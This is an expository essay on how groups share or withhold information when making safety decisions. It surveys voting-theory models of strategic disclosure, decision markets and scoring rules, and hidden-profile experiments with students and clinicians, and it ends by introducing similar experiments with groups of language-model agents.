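*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real juries to the model: jurors can communicate, and the trial ends in a mistrial if they cannot agree. It shows that with either feature, honest voting can be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

He modelled communication as a straw poll, in which jurors cast a non-binding practice vote, hear the totals, and then vote for real. If they would all want the same verdict once they knew everything, nobody gains by lying in the practice vote, because a lie only misleads people who would otherwise have done what the liar wants. So a safety veto does no harm in a group whose members have the same limit and talk first.

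Allowing a mistrial gives inspectors a different reason to vote honestly. Suppose three of the inspectors, who again want to approve if safety is more likely than not, must all vote the same way, or a new group of three starts again with fresh tests. Consider an inspector with a bad result whose two colleagues have good ones. If she approves, the decision is right 75% of the time. If she refuses, the case goes to a group that will be right 27 times out of 28, so she refuses. If her colleagues also have bad results, the decision will be right 27 times out of 28 however she votes. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, provided that starting again has no drawbacks.

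This supports a veto that leads to another review instead of a final refusal. But it takes about 2.3 groups on average to find a unanimous one, and a donated lung may not keep that long.

Coughlan's straw poll result depends on the members wanting the same thing. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that the poll cannot bring out all the information under any voting rule when members have different limits and know one another's limits. They then ask what happens when members are unsure about one another's limits.

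In their example, three jurors each have one piece of evidence. In a safety version, three engineers each have one test result. A cautious engineer approves only if all three results are good, and a relaxed one approves unless all three are bad. Each engineer knows her own type but not the others'.

Suppose a relaxed engineer has a bad result, everyone has a veto, and she expects her colleagues to report honestly. If both of them report bad results, she wants to refuse, and she can still use her veto whatever she said about her own test. If at least one reports a good result, she wants to approve, and claiming a good result herself might win over a cautious colleague. She can therefore gain from lying without risking a worse outcome for herself. The cautious colleague then approves an operation believing that all three tests went well.

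Under majority rule the same lie is risky. If both colleagues are relaxed and have bad results, her false report will persuade them to approve an operation that all three would refuse if they knew the truth, and she cannot stop it alone. Let q be the chance that a colleague is cautious and a the accuracy of each test, with even odds of safety at the start. For the relaxed engineer with a bad result, honesty pays when

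((1 − q)/q)² ≥ a(1 − a) / (a³ + (1 − a)³).

If the two types are equally common, any test that beats guessing is accurate enough. If 60% of engineers are cautious, the tests must be at least 74% accurate. The figure rises to 94% if 80% are cautious, and to 99% if 90% are. The reverse holds for a cautious engineer with a good result, who has the most reason to lie when relaxed colleagues are common.

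Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that when every member has a veto, full honesty in the discussion is an equilibrium only if everyone can be certain that the members would never disagree once all the evidence was public. The theorem assumes that members agree which way each piece of evidence points, and that some combination of evidence would persuade all of them to act. If full honesty is an equilibrium when every member has a veto, it is also an equilibrium under every rule that needs fewer votes.

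This is a serious objection to giving everyone a safety veto, since the members of a real committee rarely have the same limits. But the theorem is about full disclosure, and it does not show that members with vetoes disclose less on average. Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open how partial disclosure compares with and without vetoes.

They also conclude that requiring people to state their biases before a discussion works against full disclosure. In the example, honesty under majority rule depends on the engineers not knowing who is cautious. This seems a weak reason to drop declarations of interest in safety work, where listeners need them to judge claims they cannot check.

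In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any form of discussion before the vote, including several rounds, private messages and a mediator. They prove that all voting rules then make the same outcomes possible, except those that require unanimity to act or unanimity to refuse. In one of their examples, four jurors who cannot talk can reach a particular pattern of verdicts if conviction takes two votes, but not if it takes three. Once they can talk, they can reach it under either rule.

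In the proof, the group chooses an option during the discussion and then votes for it unanimously. Under any intermediate rule, no single voter can change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. Whether members tell the truth beforehand depends on how the group uses what they say, and this can be the same whether acting takes two votes or eleven. The group doesn't need a mediator, because one round of public statements is enough, with two members also announcing random numbers if the group needs to choose by lottery.

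Under unanimity, the group can reach only outcomes it could also reach under non-unanimous rules, and sometimes not all of them. Some of the outcomes that unanimity rules out are bad ones, so losing them is not an argument against vetoes. Gerardi and Yariv describe twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom want to acquit. If conviction takes eleven votes, all twelve voting to convict is an equilibrium, because no juror can change the verdict alone. If conviction takes all twelve votes, any of the nine can prevent it by voting to acquit. It is odd for those nine to vote to convict, and Gerardi and Yariv also prove a version of their theorem that excludes such votes, for juries where every member is open to changing their mind.

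A veto therefore keeps a group from ignoring an objection that one member is sure of. It also lets a member who wants approval hide a worrying fact more safely, since she can still refuse if the others reveal something worse. A safety committee that keeps the veto needs another way to get her to disclose that fact.

### When silence gives the secret away

In these voting models, members can say anything about their evidence, and nobody can check what they say. If the evidence is verifiable, its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that suspicion of silence can then be enough on its own to make the holder disclose the evidence.

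Suppose an independent laboratory grades cranes from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (sound), with all grades equally likely. A manufacturer's engineer wants approval, and everyone knows he has the laboratory's certificate. If the group treated silence as a sign of an average crane, with grade 3, he would show a 4 or a 5. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so he would also show a 3. By the same reasoning he would show a 2. Only an engineer with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the group can infer from his silence that the grade is 1.

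The group must know which way the engineer wants the decision to go, be sure that he has a certificate to show, and act on its suspicion. Nobody has to punish him or appeal to his conscience.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens without that last condition. If a manager may have no information, investors cannot tell when he stays silent whether he is hiding bad news or has no news.

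A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an operation is hazardous. With probability k, whether or not there is a hazard, an engineer has conclusive evidence about it. He wants approval, so he shows evidence of safety and hides evidence of a hazard. He is then silent in every hazardous case, and in safe cases only when he has no evidence:

Pr(hazard | silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − k)).

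| Chance that the engineer has evidence | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

When hazards are rarer, the engineer's silence may not raise the chance of one enough for the group to refuse. If the chance of a hazard is 2% and the engineer has evidence half the time, silence raises it only to 3.9%. A group with a limit of 5% would approve every hazardous operation, whereas an honest engineer would have stopped half of them. If he has evidence 90% of the time, silence raises the chance to 17% and the group refuses. It then stops every hazardous operation, but also the one safe operation in ten for which the engineer has no evidence.

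The obvious remedy is to make k as large as possible. If the group requires a test before every operation and the laboratory logs every completed test, the engineer cannot claim to have no result. A log without the requirement would be less useful, because an engineer who expects the group to approve untested operations could choose not to run the test.

Verifiable evidence also changes the argument about vetoes. The relaxed engineer with a bad result can still hide it, but she can no longer claim a good one. When everyone has a veto, a member who wants refusal can simply refuse, so only a member who wants approval can gain by hiding a result, and colleagues can safely treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Under majority rule, they may not know whether a silent colleague is relaxed and hiding a bad result or cautious and hiding a good one. A veto is therefore better for disclosure than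 majority rule if everyone is known to hold a result. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found the reverse for claims that nobody can check.

This reversal fails when some members may hold no evidence. Wang (2021), in *Evidence and fully revealing deliberation with non-consequentialist jurors*, studies a committee whose members each receive evidence only with some probability and can hide any they receive. The members also care about more than the verdict, and under any voting rule some of them risk nothing by hiding what they know.

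### When hiding an argument pays

A participant can also withhold an argument. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson studied this in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. In their model, each agent holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. A judge then picks the winning arguments by grounded semantics, the cautious rule that ProCLAIM's mediator uses. Each agent wants as many of its own arguments as possible to win.

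Rahwan and Larson show that this procedure is strategy-proof if no agent holds two arguments of which one attacks the other, directly or indirectly. Strategy-proof means that no agent gains by hiding an argument, whatever the others reveal. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks. If the number is even, the first argument defends the last one, since it attacks an attacker.

The earlier case of the donor with a heart infection shows why this matters. If we treat every attack as one-way, the infection (O) attacks the proposal to transplant the organ (P), the offer of penicillin (B) attacks O, and the patient's allergy to penicillin (C) attacks B.

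Suppose first that the patient's hospital holds P and B, and the donor's hospital holds O and C. Within each pair, one argument defends the other, so the condition holds. If both hospitals reveal everything, C and O win and the group refuses the organ. The patient's hospital cannot improve its outcome by hiding B, and the donor's hospital would lose by hiding C, because B would then defeat O.

In reality the patient's hospital is the one that knows about the allergy, so it holds P, B and C, and C attacks B. If it reveals everything, C is its only winning argument. If it hides C, B defeats O, and both P and B win. Hiding the allergy gives the hospital two winning arguments instead of one, and the patient gets an organ that could harm him.

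So the theorem is reassuring only when nobody holds a fact that damages their own case, and those are the facts that people discussing safety most need. The model is also limited because it assumes participants simply care how many arguments they win, which may not be true of a hospital that only wants the organ.

Grounded semantics has no place for suspicion, because it treats a hidden argument the same as one that does not exist. A designer could build suspicion in by adding a standing objection to B, "nobody has shown that the patient tolerates penicillin", which only the patient's allergy record can defeat. Hiding the allergy would then no longer save B. Since hospitals nearly always have such a record, this is close to the case where the engineer is known to hold a certificate. But somebody has to think of each standing objection in advance, as with ProCLAIM's critical questions.

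### Paying for accurate forecasts

Instead of trying to force evidence out, a group can pay people for accurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating what she really believes. For example, let x be 1 if an accident happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reported risk. The quadratic rule pays

1 − (x − r)².

If the forecaster believes that the risk is p, her expected payment is

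1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest when r = p. An engineer who believes 30% expects 0.79 if she says 30%, and 0.75 if she says 10%.

This works for weather forecasts because they do not affect the weather. A safety forecast can lead the group to stop an operation, and then nobody finds out whether it would have caused an accident. Suppose the group stops any operation with a reported risk above 10% and pays nothing for forecasts it cannot test. The engineer, who believes the risk is 30%, earns nothing if she reports that, but expects to earn 0.75 if she reports 10%. The payment therefore gives her a reason to understate the risk and let a dangerous operation go ahead.

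A fixed payment for stopped operations can partly repair this. If she believes the risk is exactly 10%, her expected payment for an honest forecast is 0.91. If the group also pays 0.91 whenever it stops an operation, she prefers to stop operations she believes are riskier than 10% and to let the safer ones go ahead. But she earns the same for saying 11% as for saying 99%, so the group learns only whether she believes the risk is above or below the limit. Even a secret gain of 0.08 from an approval weakens the repair, because she will then let through risks of up to 20%.

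The problem is worse with several forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each option. The group acts on the resulting estimates, and bets on the options it rejects are void. In one version, each trader changes the public estimate and earns the difference between the score of her estimate and the score of the one she replaced.

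Suppose the public estimate of the risk is 9%, the limit is still 10%, and the last trader to bet has private evidence that puts the risk at 40%. If she says 40%, the group stops the operation and she earns nothing. If she says 10%, the operation goes ahead, and she expects to earn

(0.40 − 0.09)² − (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.0061.

The participant earns a little by correcting the estimate slightly, but nothing by giving the warning that matters. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, 2010) proves a related result. In a market that always takes the option with the best estimated chance of success, a trader can gain by exaggerating the chances of a worse option.

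Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a way to restore honest incentives in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The group must give every option some chance of going ahead, however bad it looks, and must divide each payment by the probability of the option it took. In the example, the group might run one in every hundred of the operations that the market reports as too risky, and multiply the payments for those by 100. The trader who says 40% then expects to earn

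0.01 × 100 × (0.40 − 0.09)² = 0.0961,

while saying 10% still earns only 0.0061.

The drawback is that the group must sometimes knowingly do something dangerous. With a 40% risk and a one-in-a-hundred chance of going ahead, each honest warning carries a 0.4% chance of an accident that the group could have avoided. Lowering the chance of going ahead makes the payments larger. Even at one in a hundred, the trader who says 40% owes about 15 units if the operation goes well, although the original scoring rule never paid more than 1. The group might also promise to run the operation and then, rightly, refuse, so the traders would have no reason to believe the promise.

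A random inspection would be more acceptable where it can reveal the truth. For example, the group could dismantle one in every hundred rejected cranes and pay the forecasters according to what it finds. Nobody gets hurt, but the inspection has to reveal what using the item would have revealed. Examining a discarded lung may show damage, but it cannot show how a particular patient would have done with it.

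In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a setting where an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, and the decision-maker follows the recommendation. They show that payments that always encourage the best recommendation amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

Suppose a safe operation is worth 1 to the group, an accident costs 9 and stopping is worth 0. An engineer who holds a share s of this value, and also gains a private benefit b if the operation goes ahead, will recommend it when

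s × (1 − 10p) + b > 0, which means p < 0.1 + b/(10s).

Without a private benefit, her limit is the group's limit of 10%. If b is as large as s, her limit is 20%, and if b is a tenth of s, it is 11%. So to keep her limit close to the group's, her share must be large compared with whatever else she gains from approval. A large share can be expensive, and after a serious accident few people could pay even a small share of the cost. The group also has to put a price on the harm before it can issue the shares.

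These incentives can work without a dangerous operation going ahead, because the engineer gains by stopping an operation she expects to lose money. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that such payments can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected value. An engineer can earn her full payment by recommending against an operation without mentioning the cracked weld that worries her, and the group might need to know about the weld to repair it.

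## Experiments with human groups

In experiments, people leave out important facts even when they gain nothing by hiding them. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the best-known task of this kind in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. University students chose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president.

### Choosing a student president

Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a grade average or a view on dormitory visiting hours. Candidate A had eight good attributes, while B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad attributes, and the rest were neutral. Other people had rated such attributes beforehand, and A was the pooled decision according to those ratings.

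The students met in groups of four. In some groups every member read everything. In the others, each member read ten attributes per candidate, and Stasser and Titus chose which ones so that A looked worse than he was. In one version, they did this as follows:

| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the full description | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
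| In what each member read | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Together, the four members still knew every attribute. If each had mentioned the two good points about A that only he or she knew, everyone would have known all eight.

The students wrote down which candidate they preferred, handed back the descriptions, and listed everything they could remember. Then they talked until they agreed on a candidate. Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others in their group might have different information.

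Of the 18 groups whose members had read all the information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members. Discussion made students' preferences slightly worse. In the version shown in the table, support for A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

Members' initial preferences predicted the group's decision well. In 47 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, one candidate had more initial support than any other, and that candidate won 43 times. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

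Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had discussed from what members remembered afterward. If the members had exchanged their private facts, they should have learned more of the winning candidate's bad points. Instead, they remembered more of the candidate's good points, most of which they had all read before the discussion.

Only 67% of the students who had read everything preferred A before the discussion. The fair comparison for a group with divided information is therefore a fully informed group, not a perfect score.

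### What the later studies add up to

In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Relationship | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| More discussion of shared than of private facts | 0.69 | 23 |
| Sharing information of any kind, and performance | 0.42 | 43 |
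| Discussing private facts, and performance | 0.50 | 25 |
| Talking openly in general, and performance | 0.32 | 19 |

The first figure would be near zero if groups spent equal time on shared and private facts. The last two suggest that discussing private facts helps a group more than having a friendly, talkative meeting. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found the same thing within a single experiment. Groups of three tried to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and only the amount of private information they discussed affected how well they chose.

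These correlations do not show how much a team would gain by sharing more, since competent teams may share more to begin with. The correlation was also weaker, at 0.21 across eight studies, when researchers measured performance objectively, for example by profits or simulation scores.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams share information least when sharing would help them most. Teams shared more when their members were similar, and when more of them could have found the answer alone. The preference for shared facts was stronger on questions of judgement (0.86) than on questions whose answer one member could demonstrate to the others (0.62). This is discouraging for safety decisions, because a doctor who thinks a lung is too risky often cannot prove it.

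Another large review is a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when their information was divided than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups tended to talk for longer, but they spent more of the discussion on shared facts. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper about online meetings in children's cardiology, cites another of its results: groups that communicated by computer shared as much private information, and decided as well, as groups that met in person. (Researchers have since given such tasks to people as a comparison for language models, in a set of tasks called HiddenBench.)

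### Why private facts don't change the decision

Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact that he or she knows. A private fact then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four members know comes up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

If each member of a group of eight independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all eight has a 94% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one member. This gap arises even if nobody prefers to discuss shared facts.

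Stasser and Titus call this biased sampling, and they add a second bias: people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because those facts come to mind more easily and partly because others expect them to argue for their own side. In a 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, groups of three and six mentioned 46% of the shared facts and 18% of the private ones. If each member who knew a fact had an 18% chance of mentioning it, groups of three would mention 45% of the shared facts and groups of six 70%, so chance could account for a gap of this size.

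*Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) showed that full disclosure often does not lead a group to a good decision. Participants received some of the facts about job candidates, formed a preference, and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Few of those who had started with the wrong candidate switched to the right one. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that went against it.

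People may discount a fact that conflicts with their beliefs without meaning to. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) suggests that they examine such a fact more closely and therefore find more wrong with it.

A written discussion is harder to use than a plain list, so Faulmüller and colleagues repeated the test with three one-page lists describing candidates for a professorship. Each list by itself made candidate B look best, but together they showed that candidate A was best.

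| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose, then read the other two alone | 25% of 16 people |
| Read all three lists before choosing | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one complete list before choosing | 87% of 15 people |
| Read one list each, chose, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |
| Read the complete list, chose, then discussed in threes | All 5 groups |

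People in the first two rows read the same pages and had as much time as they wanted. The only difference was that those in the first row chose a candidate after one page, which seems to have cut their success from 78% to 25%. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Fixed preferences don't explain all the failures, though. Suppose each of three members has a 25% chance of seeing the answer once all the facts are shared, and that one member who sees it can convince the others. Then 58% of groups (1 − 0.75³) would succeed and 42% would fail, which is close to the estimate by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of groups would fail even with perfect disclosure. In their experiment 93% failed, so groups probably also left facts out or settled on B before anybody had considered the rest.

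Another explanation is that people trust facts that someone else can confirm. When one student says that B is a good organiser and two others say they read that too, the fact sounds more reliable than one that only one student has read. Faulmüller and colleagues cite several experiments in which confirmation made facts seem more accurate and more relevant.

Another experiment tested whether fixed preferences depend on colleagues confirming facts. Participants read a record of a discussion in which two colleagues confirmed facts that mostly favoured B. Some participants had started with facts that favoured C. If confirmation drove their choices, they should have moved to B, but 58% stayed with C, while 19% moved to B and 23% found A. The same share, 58%, stayed with B when B was their first choice and their colleagues' confirmations supported it, so people stick to a first choice even without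 anyone's support.

It is often sensible to trust a fact that several people confirm, because people who checked separately are less likely to share a mistake. In these experiments, however, everyone had read the same sheet, so hearing three people repeat it added almost no evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people are bad at allowing for this, and that repetition alone gives an argument extra weight. The clinicians in the earlier example made the same error without any discussion, because their two shared reassuring facts influenced all three votes.

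These explanations call for different remedies. If information goes unmentioned by chance, a chair can draw it out by asking each member in turn, but this will not help if members have already chosen B and discount whatever they hear about A.

### Remedies for disclosure and remedies for the decision

Stasser, Taylor and Hanna structured the discussion in some of their groups by telling members to review the candidates' attributes before settling on a choice. Those groups discussed more facts, but everybody already knew most of the extra ones. The instruction got people to say more but did not identify which facts the others lacked.

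Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch report a more favourable result for structure, which had a correlation of 0.44 with the discussion of private facts across 11 studies. Their definition of structure ranges from an instruction to share information to a format that makes sure everyone takes part, and the stronger formats may explain the better result. Discussion of private facts was also somewhat more closely linked to performance in structured meetings (0.46) than in unstructured ones (0.34), although the margins of error overlap.

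**Announced expert roles.** In a 1995 experiment, Stewart and Stasser told some groups which member knew most about which candidate. Those groups mentioned more of the private facts, and when they mentioned one, they were more likely to include it in their written record. Members probably learn from the announcement that the others are relying on them for a subject, and the others probably have more reason to believe them when nobody can confirm what they say. Announcing roles takes little effort and would suit a transplant meeting, where one doctor could be responsible for the donor's infections and another for the patient's drugs. These results are evidence of better disclosure, but they concern only what the groups mentioned and recorded, so they don't show that the groups made better decisions.

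Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had students read a murder mystery and then discuss who did it. They told some groups that the clues were enough to identify the murderer and others that the clues might not be. The groups that expected a definite answer paid more attention to the critical private clues and named the right suspect more often. A safety committee usually can't honestly tell its members that their information is enough to settle the question, because nobody knows whether it is.

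**Genuine dissent.** Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. In a second version of their task, the information favoured B for two members and C for the other two. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% when the information favoured B for everyone. This was the opposite of what they had expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, conflicting information doesn't guarantee disagreement, and some of these groups probably agreed anyway.

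In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, forming the groups according to which candidate each person actually preferred. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and better still when one member already preferred the right one. The groups that disagreed also discussed the facts more intensively and, to a lesser extent, more even-handedly.

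Because a chair cannot order people to disagree sincerely, she can ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the favoured option whatever he really thinks. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. A safety committee most needs help when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong option, and according to the paper, the benefit may be smaller in those cases.

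**Withholding first preferences.** In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some participants which options their colleagues preferred before showing them their colleagues' facts. Participants who received only the facts made better decisions. Knowing the preferences led people to pay less attention to the facts. Since both sets of participants could read the same facts, withholding preferences improves how people combine information even when no additional facts are disclosed. Groups that met face to face also made better decisions if they did not begin by exchanging preferences.

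This is hard to combine with dissent, because members who keep their preferences to themselves can't tell that they disagree. A group could reasonably collect the facts first, then have everyone state a preference at the same time, and then discuss the differences. No single experiment described here tested that sequence. The sequence also wouldn't solve the problem that Faulmüller and colleagues found, because a member can still silently settle on B after reading her own file.

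| Remedy | Evidence on disclosure | Evidence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to review the facts first | More facts, but mostly shared ones | Little direct evidence |
| Announced expert roles | More private facts mentioned and recorded | Not shown |
| Belief that the clues are sufficient | More attention to critical clues | Better |
| Genuine dissent | More intensive, less one-sided discussion | Better |
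| Devil's advocate | Unclear | Better, with more personal conflict |
| Withholding first preferences | No extra facts needed | Better |

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, build a general model on the same distinction. In their model, a group has to discuss information intensively and without bias, and then process it in the same way. A protocol that deals only with the discussion addresses only the first of these requirements.

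### Doctors with divided case information

A medical team's diagnosis is closer to a safety decision than students' choice of a fictional president. In the 1990s, James Larson, Caryn Christensen and colleagues asked teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student to diagnose hypothetical patients. Each member first watched a different version of a videotaped interview with the patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and others in only one.

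Much like the students, the doctors discussed more of the shared facts than the private ones and brought up the shared ones earlier. The team leaders repeated more of the case information than the other members did, and they repeated private facts more and more often as the discussion went on. A group can easily overlook a private fact that somebody mentions only once, and a leader who repeats it gives the others another chance to use it.

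*Zoom and its Discontents* cites a study in which clinical teams made significantly more diagnostic errors on hidden-profile cases, where information was divided among members, than on comparison cases. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review, adds that more experienced participants were not significantly more accurate in work that Christensen published in 2000. This may be because medical knowledge is little help to a doctor who has not heard the relevant fact.

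### Sharing risk estimates among clinicians

*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,941 clinicians. It tested the exchange of estimates, not facts. Every clinician in a trial read the same description of a patient, so none of them had private information about the case.

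The clinicians had two minutes to use an app to estimate a patient's risk, for example the chance of a serious heart problem within six weeks, and to choose a treatment. They then answered the same questions twice more. In the network condition, each clinician belonged to an anonymous network of 40 people and saw the average risk estimate of four of them before answering again. Nobody saw what treatment the others had chosen, or why. In the control condition, clinicians reconsidered their answers on their own. There were seven patient descriptions and 84 trials, 56 of them with networks.

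| | Networks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of risk estimates at the start | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy of risk estimates at the end | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Rise in clinicians choosing the correct treatment | 7.3 points | 4.3 points |

The estimates improved twice as much in the networks. Most of the difference came from the clinicians who were least accurate at the start. Those who were already accurate changed their estimates less, so the group's estimates moved towards theirs without anyone needing to know who the experts were.

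The best clinicians in the networks did no worse than the best in the control condition, which the paper describes as not getting worse. The average accuracy of the top quarter fell in both conditions, from about 97% to 94% in the networks and 95% in the control condition. Among the least accurate quarter, the share choosing the correct treatment rose from 23% to 35% in the networks and from 25% to 32% in the control condition, so most of them were still choosing the wrong treatment at the end.

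The two sets of clinicians may also have differed in makeup. Men made up 74% of the control condition and 63% of the networks. Centola and colleagues report no significant differences between the conditions, but if those percentages cover every clinician, chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples this large. The gap is less worrying because the two conditions started with almost the same accuracy.

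These results fit the theory of exchanging estimates. Each clinician has some medical knowledge that others lack, and an estimate passes on some of that knowledge's effect. The people in the app did not behave like ideal reasoners, but moving a bad guess towards the average of four others usually helps anyway. It helps much less when the average is wrong for a reason that one person knows. If one clinician in each network had known that the patient was allergic to a drug, her estimate would have been one number among four, and nobody could have asked her about it. She probably wouldn't have changed her estimate, which would have given it some influence, but her colleagues would have taken it for an ordinary opinion.

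Centola and colleagues gave everyone an equal number of connections. They warn that doctors in real hospitals often listen most to a few senior people, and that one person's mistake can spread in such networks.

### Competition and voting rules

Students in the hidden profile experiments might have had motives of their own, such as winning the argument or finishing early. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a test in which the researchers gave all the members the same preferences about what made an option good and tied their pay to making a good choice. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time, which suggests that groups can fail even when nobody has a reason to hide information.

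In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (2009), Toma and Butera gave groups of three a hidden-profile task and led members of some groups to compete with one another and members of other groups to cooperate. Competing members held back more of their private facts than cooperating members did, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in the sharing of facts that everyone already had. Competing members were also more reluctant to abandon their first preferences, and they made worse decisions.

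The drop in decision quality was associated with the competitors' refusal to abandon their first preferences, not with their withholding of information. In a second experiment, Toma and Butera traced the competitors' behaviour partly to mistrust. People who think their colleagues are trying to beat them will suspect what they say, so a rule that forced the competitors to disclose everything might have done little good. The factory and treatment plant from the wastewater example could have the same problem even if the law made both hand over their logbooks.

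Economists have tested the theory of voting and strategic silence more directly. Goeree and Yariv, in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), gave each member of a group a private, imperfect clue about which of two possibilities was true. The group then voted by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the vote to match the truth, and in others the members' interests conflicted.

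When members couldn't talk, the voting rules led to different results, roughly as the theory predicts. When they could talk before voting, the differences were much smaller, and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Members mostly sent their messages to the whole group and told the truth about their clues.

This result agrees with Gerardi and Yariv's proof that discussion can make most voting rules equivalent. But the participants were more honest than Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem about vetoes would suggest. Many people seem to tell the truth even when in theory they have a reason to lie, at least when the stakes are small and they would gain little by lying. An engineer whose job depends on a project going ahead has a stronger reason to lie than a student in a laboratory.

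These experiments give some evidence that deliberate hiding is not the main cause of failure among people who broadly want the same thing. They don't rule out that withholding is a serious problem when someone stands to lose a lot, because ethics committees would not let researchers reproduce such high stakes.

### Where constructed tasks differ from safety decisions

In a hidden profile, the researchers decide in advance which option is best and which facts show it, so they can measure exactly how far a group falls short of the decision it would make if its members pooled their information. This is a big advantage, but the method also has several drawbacks.

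One limitation of these experiments is that they measure how often groups solve hidden profiles, but not how often hidden profiles occur. When shared and private facts support the same option, as they probably often do, a quick vote gives the right answer. Suppose a protocol raises the success rate on hidden profiles from 20% to 50%. If one safety decision in five is a hidden profile, the protocol corrects 6% of all decisions. If only one in 500 is, it corrects 0.06%, and the extra meeting time could easily outweigh the benefit.

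Many of these tasks also require the group to weigh a lot of small facts. In the version of the student election shown above, a member who counted every good and bad point equally would need to hear at least six of the nine relevant private facts held by the others before preferring A to B. If each fact had an independent 18% chance of coming up, that would happen in about 0.2% of discussions. But a single mention of a penicillin allergy can settle a decision, and at the same rate the allergy would come up in 18% of discussions. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often groups would miss a single decisive fact, and they are a better guide to decisions that depend on several moderate risks adding up.

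The experiments make it easy to notice that a fact matters. A participant gets a page of attributes that are all relevant to the question, while a hospital doctor has to pick out one line in a thick file. In most of these studies, the researchers also tell participants that their colleagues' information may differ from their own.

All the facts given to participants in these experiments are true. In a hospital, an observation that only one person has made is more likely to be wrong than one that three people have checked, so some caution about private information is justified. A protocol that got people to give every unconfirmed report full weight would score well in these experiments but might do worse on a ward.

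Most laboratory groups consist of strangers who meet once, which seems to affect how they share information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when each member held clues that the others lacked. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information. A surgical team that has worked together for years may therefore be better at pooling information than the experiments suggest, unless its members have learned not to contradict the surgeon.

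Participants in these experiments usually have to pick one of the options given. They can't order another test, telephone the donor's family or postpone the decision. Those are often the best choices for a committee that suspects it is missing something. A group that answered "we don't know enough to choose" would fail in most of these experiments, although that answer might be right in a real operating theatre.

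## Experiments with groups of language models

Groups of language models also fail hidden-profile tasks. In these experiments, each agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and facts. The agents take turns writing messages that all of them can read. Researchers can repeat the same discussion many times and change one rule at a time. They can also force an agent to state a fact, which they can't do with student participants.

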